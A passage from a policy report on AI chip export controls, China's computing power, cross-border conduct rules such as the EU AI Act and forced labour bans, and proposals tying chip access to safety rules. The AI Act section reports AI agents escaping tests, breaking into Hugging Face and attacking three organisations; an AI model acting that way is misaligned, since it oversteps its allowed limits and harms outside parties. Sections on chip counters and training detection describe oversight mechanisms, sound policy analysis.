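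The check still helps BIS decide whom to visit. If 98 of 100 data centres reply promptly, its officer in Singapore can concentrate on the other two. But a prompt reply from Johor does not show who is using the chip there, since a Chinese tenant would pass the test as easily as a Malaysian one. The check also does not show what the tenant is training or how, so a rule on safety testing would need other evidence.

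The cost is uncertain, because nobody has run such a system across millions of chips. If BIS or Nvidia rented 200 servers at $10,000 a year each, they would cost $2 million a year. Nvidia's recent chips already have signing keys, so they would mainly need software. Securing that software and following up failed checks would cost more than the servers, and Nvidia could lose foreign customers who don't want an American company to know where their hardware is. The Chinese government has cited the calls for tracking as a reason to distrust Nvidia.

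The industry is somewhat divided over whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that chip tracking was of course feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. Its own tool suggests that he is broadly right about the technology, but not necessarily about how well it would resist a determined smuggler.

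The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March, would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a mechanism on exported chips that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them, according to the central passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism would not necessarily involve timed replies, since periodic audits at the buyer's site or statements from the company would also count. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that an operator who expects an audit can prepare for it, which is why nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits. The requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so it would seem to miss most chips already installed abroad. The Business Times reports that the act is in the same pending defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act.

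### China's share of computing power

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power run from about 5 to 14 per cent, mainly because they count different things.

| What is counted | China's share | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chips owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | just over 5% | no | no |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggling | about 8% | yes | no |
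| Computing power that ended up in China since 2022 | about 10% | if customs recorded them | no |
| ChinaTalk's estimate of all that Chinese users can reach | about 14% | yes | yes |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the third from its *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the American share since 2022 at 72 per cent. The last uses ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), against a world total of about 20 million. That range alone puts China's share between 9 and 24 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of verified Chinese systems are lower bounds, because little is known about the country's data centres.

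The gap in computing power between the United States and China has been widening. Yam News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported from Epoch AI's data that the United States acquired 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker. Its large data centres are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

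### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million amount to 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent, but it compares Huawei with all American production.

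Memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI's breakdown of the year's output shows how much of it depends on foreign supplies.

| Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | slower Chinese memory in place of high-bandwidth memory |
| 430,000 | high-bandwidth memory from a Samsung stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | other smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

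About a third of Huawei's chips need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. CXMT and other Chinese makers are expanding, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. By then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computation as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times, so the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. These projections come from company roadmaps, and SMIC has surprised forecasters before.

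Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 equals three-quarters of what Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce in 2026. Better enforcement could therefore deny China nearly as much computing power as Huawei adds in a year.

### The lag of Chinese models

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity in October.

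Both figures compare models that anyone can download with models that anyone can pay to use. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the laboratories may be greater. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which could explain why the lag is longer in hacking, where a model has to complete a long attack instead of answering questions. The leaders are also moving faster, so a three-month lag in 2026 represents more progress than it did in 2023.

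A chip shortage cannot fully explain the lag either. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind, although Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford. The lag evidently also depends on how much a company spends on its open models and what it chooses to publish.

### Costs to American and allied companies

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what export controls cost the companies that obey them. It used supply-chain records to find American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had restricted, and compared their share prices and accounts with those of companies without such customers. Around the announcements, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the market, an average loss of $857 million each and about $130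 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Many dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted as well, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in allied countries.

The comparison is good, but it mainly covers the listing of individual companies, before the broad chip controls had much effect. Suppliers with Chinese customers were also more exposed to the trade war that began in 2018, which could explain part of the later fall in profits. A drop in share price over a few weeks reflects investors' expectations, which may have been wrong.

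Nvidia's losses from the controls have been large in dollars but small relative to its growth. It took a charge of $4.5 billion when the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, about 2 per cent of its sales for that financial year. The long-run loss could be bigger. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the controls at about 90 per cent. The broker Bernstein, cited in Park's *The Great Decoupling*, projects a fall from 39 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2026. Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But until supply catches up with world demand, Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what it would have sold in China, so losing that market costs it little.

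ASML initially benefited from the controls. China's share of its sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024 as Chinese factories stocked up, then fell to about a fifth. A study using data only through 2024 would therefore show the benefit to ASML but miss the later decline.

### What would have happened anyway

These numbers alone don't measure the controls' effect, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. Before October 2023, China and a few other restricted markets brought in 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. By a rough estimate, if China had kept a share like that, it would now have about twice the computing power it has. But American cloud companies have multiplied their spending since then, so China's share would probably have fallen somewhat even without controls. Beijing has also told companies not to buy chips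 that Washington would let them have, and that part of the shortage results from its own policy.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, modelled what would happen if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a proposed chip with half the power of its best. It found that Chinese laboratories could build computers as powerful as the American ones at about 20 per cent higher cost. The finding shows what the controls withhold, but not what Chinese developers would do with the chips or whether their government would let them buy any.

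Stockpiles delay the effects of export controls. Huawei's 2025 chips used TSMC silicon and Korean memory that it had stockpiled, and Chinese factories still run machines they bought in 2023. A control can therefore appear to have failed for two or three years before it takes effect. Scarcity also changes what companies build and buy. DeepSeek designed its software around the H800's slow links, and may have become more efficient than it would have with better chips. Customers who would once have bought from Nvidia turned to Huawei because imports were scarce.

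Supporters of the controls can point to China's limited supply of computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the aim was always to limit computing power for advanced AI, and by that measure China has perhaps a tenth of the world's supply and Huawei is not closing the gap. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* agrees about Huawei. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. On this view, the small lag in Chinese models is misleading, because Chinese developers can learn from published research and from American models' answers, which takes much less computing than making the original advances. They are less able to run thousands of experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users, and Epoch AI notes that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The argument becomes stronger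 if AI systems begin to do most AI research, since progress would then depend even more on how many of them a laboratory can run. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats this possibility as central to the current dispute in Washington.

Critics point out that four years after the controls began, anyone, including armed forces, can download and use a Chinese model that is a few months behind the best American ones. Most military uses need far less computing power than a leading laboratory does, so a country with a tenth of the world's supply has plenty for the purpose BIS named in 2022. At the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers have brought in more than half of China's computing power. Critics also argue that the controls have given Huawei a protected home market and the revenue to improve its chips, so the United States might lose its chokepoint within a decade or two.

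Supporters of the controls have better evidence on chips, and critics have better evidence on models. Both can be right, because the controls seem to have made computing power scarce in China without yet keeping its best models far behind. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the scarcity will matter more later, and some of the data that would help settle this could be collected.

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that buyers are still short. If that premium disappeared while Chinese demand kept growing, smuggling or Huawei would have filled the gap. Tests that no developer has seen in advance would show whether the three-month lag is real. Records of how much computing each Chinese model took, and how much of its training data came from American models, would show whether Chinese developers are more efficient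 or mainly good at following American ones. Huawei's output in 2027 is perhaps the best test, because that should be the first year without the foreign memory stockpile. If output stalls, the controls on memory and chipmaking machines are working, but if it doubles again on Chinese memory, the critics were right about substitution. Large imports of H200s would spoil part of this test, since Chinese companies would then need fewer of Huawei's chips.

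## Conduct rules that already cross borders

Chip controls have made computing power scarcer in China, but they set no standards for how anyone there builds AI. Governments do enforce standards on human rights, labour and safety beyond their borders, mostly by deciding what companies may sell at home. Export controls have played a smaller part, mainly in the trade in surveillance technology.

### Human rights as a ground for export control

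In October 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over the treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI developers SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) linked the police to "mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" and said the companies had enabled such abuses. The listing required suppliers to get a licence before sending any of the 28 organisations anything subject to US law, and BIS set a presumption of denial for nearly everything except some protective and detection equipment. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time BIS had listed companies for human-rights abuses that did not otherwise involve goods under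 its control.

BIS first based the listings on American foreign policy interests in general, and later made human rights an explicit ground. Since 2020 its officials have been able to consider human rights when reviewing an application for any item. A March 2023 rule made "protecting human rights worldwide" a basis for listing, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023). BIS listed 11 organisations in Burma, China, Nicaragua and Russia on human-rights grounds, and can also send private notices to exporters on the same grounds, as a summary on JD Supra explains.

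The effect on the listed companies has varied. Hikvision's revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, because it had a large home market and could replace many American parts. The Israeli spyware company NSO Group, which BIS listed in 2021, was much more vulnerable. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that American controls and sanctions are widely credited with a significant impact on spyware firms, although other measures contributed.

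There is also some evidence of changed conduct. Five of the organisations listed in 2023 were Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang, and in December 2024 the press reported that Hikvision was ending its contracts with local governments there. Hikvision itself could apply to leave the list, but BIS publishes no conditions that guarantee removal. The committee that runs the list can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a company that reforms can't count on being removed.

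### Europe's surveillance clause

The European Union wrote human rights into its export law more directly. Regulation 2021/821 covers "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed to watch people covertly through their data or communications. Some are on the EU's control list and always need a licence. Article 5, a catch-all for the rest, requires a licence if the exporter's government says that an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. According to the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, an exporter whose own checks reveal such a purpose must notify the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

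Article 5 could apply to a good deal of AI. The guidelines give facial recognition, emotion recognition and video surveillance as examples of unlisted technology that may call for vigilance. But governments have hardly used the clause. Bromley and Maletta found no report of a government telling an exporter that it needed a licence under Article 5, or of an exporter notifying a government. By October 2024, only five member states had introduced an automatic licence requirement for certain unlisted items. One likely reason the clause is rarely used is that a company has to report on its own customer and may lose the sale.

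The available figures therefore mostly describe listed items. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) counts 320 applications to export surveillance items to 71 destinations in 2024. Governments approved 293 and refused 13. In 2022, they refused 37 of the 288 applications in the data that Bromley and Maletta collected. In these figures, refusals fell from about 13 per cent of applications to 4 per cent. Governments may have become more lenient, or exporters may have stopped applying for licences they expected to be refused. The comparison is also uncertain because only 14 member states supplied data for 2022.

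Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the Commission publishes the types of technology and the destinations separately. *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch sent information requests to all 27 member states but filled only a fraction of the gaps. It found exports to two countries with records of repression, from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The Commission replied that so few companies export these products that figures showing technology and destination together might identify them. That is a real commercial concern, but the regulation was meant to let the public judge such sales, which is impossible with the present figures. The European Commission (2026) has begun an overall evaluation of the regulation, an opportunity to change the reporting.

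In March 2023 the United States also launched a voluntary code of conduct for governments under its Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, and 25 states have endorsed it. The *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, as published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), commits them to "make efforts" to control exports to buyers who could misuse them for serious abuses, to share information and to seek assurances from recipients. It creates no list of items, no inspections and no penalties. Israel, where NSO is based, is not among the 25. Bromley and Maletta note that the Trump administration has not formally dropped the initiative, but they doubt the administration will lead it as its predecessor did.

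A producer can also avoid controls by moving its work to another country. After the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software to its list, the maker of the FinSpy spyware reportedly shifted that work to countries outside the arrangement. For AI, governments also have not agreed on which uses are unacceptable. SIPRI notes that no convention identifies the military and security uses of AI that would justify especially strict controls. It suggests that governments state more clearly which uses should trigger controls and add sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to control lists. The United States may be moving the other way, since the proposed rules that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) list as withdrawn by BIS include one on crime-control items, the category for police equipment.

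These controls would mainly affect what buyers do with surveillance tools, even if governments used them more often. The controls do not cover how a developer tests its models or treats the people who prepare its data.

### Bans on goods made with forced labour

Importing countries have gone further in regulating how companies make things. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that any product made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a listed company, involved forced labour. American customs officers must keep such products out unless the importer rebuts the presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence. Importers seldom try to rebut it, and most who get their goods released show instead that the goods have no link to Xinjiang or to a listed company.

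The act has no minimum share like the one in American export rules, so a $2 aluminium bracket made from Xinjiang metal is enough to bar a $250,000 server. By August 2025 officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion. Electronics made up the largest share by value, and much of that was solar equipment, because Xinjiang produces a lot of the silicon used in solar panels.

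Companies can comply by splitting their supply chains. In *Over-Exposed* (2023), Alan Crawford and Laura Murphy of Sheffield Hallam University found solar manufacturers that made panels for the United States from silicon with no Xinjiang content and sold other product lines elsewhere. A server maker could do the same, sending servers with no Xinjiang content to Virginia and the rest to Johor. Americans could then use a model trained in Johor, because no goods would cross the US border. The act therefore keeps goods with Xinjiang content out of American data centres, but companies can still use them to produce AI for Americans.

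The United States has since added tariffs to its import bans. The law firm Thompson Hine lists duties that the US Trade Representative imposed after investigating forced labour under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. A tariff penalises an individual importer less than a ban does, but it can put pressure on a whole country.

From 14 December 2027, the EU's forced labour regulation will ban selling in the EU, or exporting from it, any product made with forced labour at any stage of production, anywhere in the world. The regulation does not presume that goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour, so officials will have to prove each case. The Commission will lead investigations outside the EU. Evidence from Xinjiang will be hard to get because the Chinese government controls access to the region and Chinese law punishes companies that help carry out foreign measures.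 The EU ban is broader than the American one but will probably stop fewer goods from Xinjiang.

### Conflict minerals and the harm to miners

The conduct rule with the longest record is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial regulation law from 2010. Congress included it to stop armed groups from profiting from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours. All four are used in electronics. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must ask where these metals in their products came from, investigate further if the metals may have come from the region, and publish a report. They may still buy metals from the region. A federal appeals court struck down part of the labelling requirement as compelled speech, and since 2017 the regulator's staff have said they would not recommend action against companies that skip the fuller investigation.

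Thousands of mines supply a few hundred smelters, so manufacturers pay for audits of the smelters and avoid those that fail. Intel announced in January 2014 that its processors were free of minerals that funded the conflict. Audits at a chokepoint can thus extend a standard far down a supply chain.

The consequences for miners were much worse. Some buyers left the region, and the Congolese government banned mining in the eastern provinces for six months from September 2010. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), compared areas with and without the affected mines and found that looting of civilians increased. They suggest that armed groups had some reason to protect miners while they could tax them steadily, but turned to robbery when the trade collapsed. Fighting also shifted towards gold, which is easier to smuggle. Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David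 Elsea (2016) estimated that the policy raised infant deaths in villages near the targeted mines by at least 143 per cent, probably because families lost income that had paid for food and health care.

These two studies cannot fully separate the effects of the American law from those of the Congolese ban, and they cover a short period. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018) used data up to 2015, well after the ban had ended. In territories with an average number of gold mines, they found 44 per cent more battles, 51 per cent more looting and 28 per cent more violence against civilians than before the law. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2024 that the rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo.

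However, Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that companies under more public scrutiny bought more from certified smelters, and that conflict in the mining regions declined after disclosures began. The rule may have worked better once certification gave buyers an alternative to leaving Congo. But much of the damage came in the first years, when the cheapest way to comply was to stop buying there. A rule on data work could cause similar damage if it led a developer to drop its contractor in Nairobi instead of paying the workers more.

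### Data labelling, energy and water

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is broader. It requires very large companies to look for serious harm to people and the environment in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to prevent or reduce it. Member states and the European Parliament cut it back heavily before it took effect. It was due to cover companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in sales. Now it will cover only those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in sales, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in sales inside the EU. These companies will not have to comply until July 2029. The revision also removed a common European right to sue and the duty to adopt a climate plan.

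| Rule | Minerals | Servers | Data labelling | Energy and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Uyghur forced labour act | if linked to Xinjiang or a listed company | on import to the US | no | no |
| US conflict minerals rule | four metals, reports only | only for those metals | no | no |
| EU forced labour regulation (December 2027) | yes | yes | doubtful | no |
| EU due diligence directive (July 2029) | yes | yes | yes, for very large companies | severe local harm |

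Data labelling mostly escapes the forced labour laws for two reasons. First, the usual legal definition of forced labour requires a threat and a worker who has not volunteered, so poor pay and distressing work do not meet it by themselves. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Second, the workers' labels travel over the internet, so customs officers never see them. It is unclear whether the EU regulation's definition of a product, written with goods in mind, would cover a trained model.

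The due diligence directive fits this work better because it covers services as well as goods, and its list of rights includes fair wages and safe conditions. From 2029, a developer the size of Google or Microsoft will have to examine its labelling contractors, but a developer with €1 billion of European sales will not, even if it uses the same ones.

The directive also covers water use so heavy that it deprives people of safe drinking water or seriously damages food production. It could therefore apply to an American cloud company's data centre in a dry part of Chile if the harm were that severe. The EU requires larger data centres on its own territory to report their energy and water use, and its AI Act requires many developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but neither law limits how much they use. Local permits and electricity prices still affect data centres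 outside Europe far more than any foreign rule does.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed it in a 2020 book. The term describes how the EU sets standards for companies worldwide without persuading any other government to adopt them. A company must meet European rules for what it sells in Europe, and may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere.

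Bradford sets out five conditions for a company to apply Europe's rules worldwide. The market must be too large to give up, and its regulators must have the skill and authority to enforce the rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or the company would already comply. They must apply to something that can't easily move to another country, such as consumers, unlike capital. And the company must find it impractical or too expensive to run a separate version for Europe.

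The last condition decides many cases. After the EU required a standard USB-C charging port, Apple put one on its iPhones worldwide in 2023 because separate designs would have cost more. By contrast, when European privacy law was about to take effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to American ones, which kept them outside that law.

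A duty on a large AI model's training data or on tests before release affects every copy, because developers train the model once, at great expense. But filters, features and release dates are easy to vary by country. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU some models that process images, citing uncertainty about EU rules. A Brussels effect is therefore more likely from rules on how a developer trains and tests a model than from rules on what it lets users do. The American order against Fable had a similarly wide effect, since it covered only foreigners but cut off Americans too.

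### The AI Act's first test

The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including one based in California that trains its models in Texas. Since August 2025, these companies have had to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place.

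Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in BIS's abandoned control on model weights. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and protect them from theft. They must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because several of these companies had published their own safety policies before the act applied.

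The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide sales. The Commission's first major case may concern AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

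Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened them. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

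The companies have a serious defence, because the act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the act reached these incidents. OpenAI might add that its incident happened before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission can answer that the duty to reduce systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development. That duty would mean little if it began only at release, since an agent can do damage as soon as it gets out of a test. The Commission can also argue that the exemption does not protect further tests of a model already on sale. Either side could win on the text alone, and the outcome will show whether the act governs how developers work or mainly what they release.

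### Withholding inputs and withholding customers

The United States' threat to withhold chips is stronger than the EU's threat to withhold access to its customers. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of $50 billion, of which $10 billion come from the EU. The largest fine under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion. If complying cost more than the profit on its European sales, the developer could leave Europe and keep the other $40 billion. Without chips, it could not train its next model for any market. The threat to withhold chips also works against a company with no customers in the country making the threat.

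Withholding customers has other advantages over withholding chips. A seller needs access to the market every day, whereas a data centre needs new chips only occasionally. The EU also publishes the duties it imposes, and a company that meets them can sell without applying for a licence. A company fined by the Commission can appeal to the EU's courts. Companies selling in the EU therefore have a better reason to spend money on compliance than most applicants for American chip licences do.

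The main rules on how companies make AI have so far come from outside national security law. The EU's AI Act requires developers in other countries to test their models and report incidents, and import bans and due diligence laws do more about labour conditions than any export control. The EU's approach is weakest against open-weight models from companies with few European sales. The AI Office could order Moonshot to stop offering Kimi K3 in Europe, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies, and a fine would be hard to collect in Beijing. American chip controls can make the next version more expensive for Moonshot to train, but they don't require Moonshot to test it.

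The two kinds of pressure can also conflict. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. European buyers can still get most chips without a licence, but their data centres depend on Nvidia. Before imposing a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic, the Commission will have to consider whether Washington might respond by restricting the chips that European companies need.

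## Proposals to make access to chips depend on conduct rules

American chip licences already require some buyers to guard their data centres and check their customers. Several researchers want governments to supply the best chips only where developers also follow rules on how they train, test and release AI. Most of them model their proposals on the rules for nuclear trade. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members may sell nuclear fuel or enrichment equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check how that country uses them.

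### Three designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large numbers of leading AI chips to any country unless a new International AI Agency had certified how that country regulates its most advanced developers. Developers in a certified country would have to notify their government before a very large training run, protect model weights, report how they use large data centres and let outsiders test their models. A country that lost its certificate could earn it back. The agreement would need only a few founding members because the United States and a handful of its allies dominate the chip supply chain.

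Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages. Governments would first give each chip an identity number and a place in a registry, then audit its successive owners, then require security features on the chip itself. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the last stage. The early steps would also help catch smugglers, so governments could take them before deciding anything about safety rules.

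*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, would require the countries that gain most from AI to share the benefits, for example through subsidised use of models, reserved computing capacity or cash. This would compensate other countries for the cost of regulation. O'Keefe warns that a country might collect its share and then leave the arrangement. Benefits that the remaining countries can stop, such as subsidised access, are therefore safer to share than copies of model weights, which they can't take back.

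*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving governments the power to stop large training runs altogether. A worldwide body would limit the size of training runs, set quotas for chip production and issue "offline licences". Each chip would count its own operations and, after using up its allowance, slow down or stop until its owner installed a new signed permission. This would work without an internet connection.

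If the limit for one training run were 10^25 operations, the proposal's example, 10,000 H100s would reach it in a month, since each performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed. The regulator could stop the chips by refusing the next month's permissions. But an allowance for each chip doesn't limit a whole project, because a developer can add more chips or split one run into several. The regulator would also have to know which chips were working together.

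| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | Global computing regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | chip-producing allies, then certified importers | the US and democratic allies, open to most states that accept the terms | as many states as possible, under a treaty |
| Obligations | regulate leading developers, track chips | regulate leading developers, share benefits, keep risky AI from non-members | limit training runs and chip production |
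| Benefits | leading chips | leading chips, aid and access to models | licensed chips, protection from dangerous training |
| Checks | agency inspections, registry, audits | expert inspections, peer review, members' intelligence | counters in chips, registry, customer checks, surprise inspections |
| Penalties | no new chips until the country complies | expulsion, loss of chips and software | expired or disabled chips, fines, sanctions |

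All three designs are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as someone using an AI system to make a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its system. None sets standards for data labellers' pay or data centres' water use. Governments could add such standards, but few of the proposed checks would help to enforce them.

### What hardware could check

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms from published engineering research to separate those that exist from those that nobody has built. Policy proposals often treat the two as equally available.

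| Readiness | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | cloud billing records, power meters, customs data, site inspections, suspension of cloud accounts |
| Needs ordinary engineering | wider customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by timed reply |
| Needs research | tamper-resistant counters, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | training runs that start only if several governments approve, limits inside chips on the size of clusters |

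In a proof of training, the developer would save the model's weights at intervals and record the data used between saves. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether it produces the same weights. Researchers have published versions of this idea, but none is yet both secure and fast enough for a leading model.

The counters would take up little space. One published design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would need at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. But buyers keep the chips on their own premises, where they can attack them, and nobody has yet built and tested counters strong enough for a treaty. Ansari argues that the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive for companies than complying, and leave traces when a state tampers with it. A government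 laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but it could hardly do this to thousands.

The mechanisms most useful for a treaty are mostly the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If chipmakers started in January 2027, both steps would be complete between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects a few allied countries to lose control of advanced chipmaking between about 2032 and 2036, so the hardware could arrive too late for those countries to impose it. These dates are one researcher's reading of the literature, but they are a good reason not to design an early agreement around hardware that doesn't exist.

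An early agreement would therefore depend on human inspectors. The IAEA's history suggests that even human inspections take time to arrange. The agency did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

### A licence for a data centre in Brazil

Suppose a Brazilian company wants 50,000 B200s for a data centre in Fortaleza, which it will rent to AI developers. It has needed an American licence since November 2026. BIS agrees to allow delivery of the chips in four batches of 12,500 over two years, on conditions that go beyond any it has published.

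| Condition | Who could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security strong enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff | an outside auditor who tries to break in | a theft that left no trace |
| 30 days' notice of any training run above 10^26 operations | BIS or a Brazilian regulator, from billing and power records | a run split between several sites |
| Outside tests before a tenant releases a model trained there | a government AI institute or an approved laboratory | abilities the tests did not cover |
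| Notice within 72 hours of stolen weights or an AI agent that escapes a test | mostly victims, employees and other companies | incidents that only the tenant knows about |

Notice has to come before training starts because the site is so powerful. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, the 50,000 chips would together perform about 4.5 × 10^19 operations per second and reach the threshold in about 26 days. If BIS relied on quarterly reports, it could learn of a model two months after the tenant had finished it.

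Billing and power records would show that a tenant was using many chips for weeks, but not always what the tenant was using them for. In tests, software has recognised AI training from power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy. If a site ran 1,000 jobs a month, 20 of them training runs, and the software misclassified 5 per cent of each kind, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. That is manageable, because inspectors could ignore the small jobs. But Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work.

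Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5 per cent of the chips had taken part in a secret run, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4 per cent of the time. Sampling helps only if each chip keeps a reliable record of what it ran, which still needs research.

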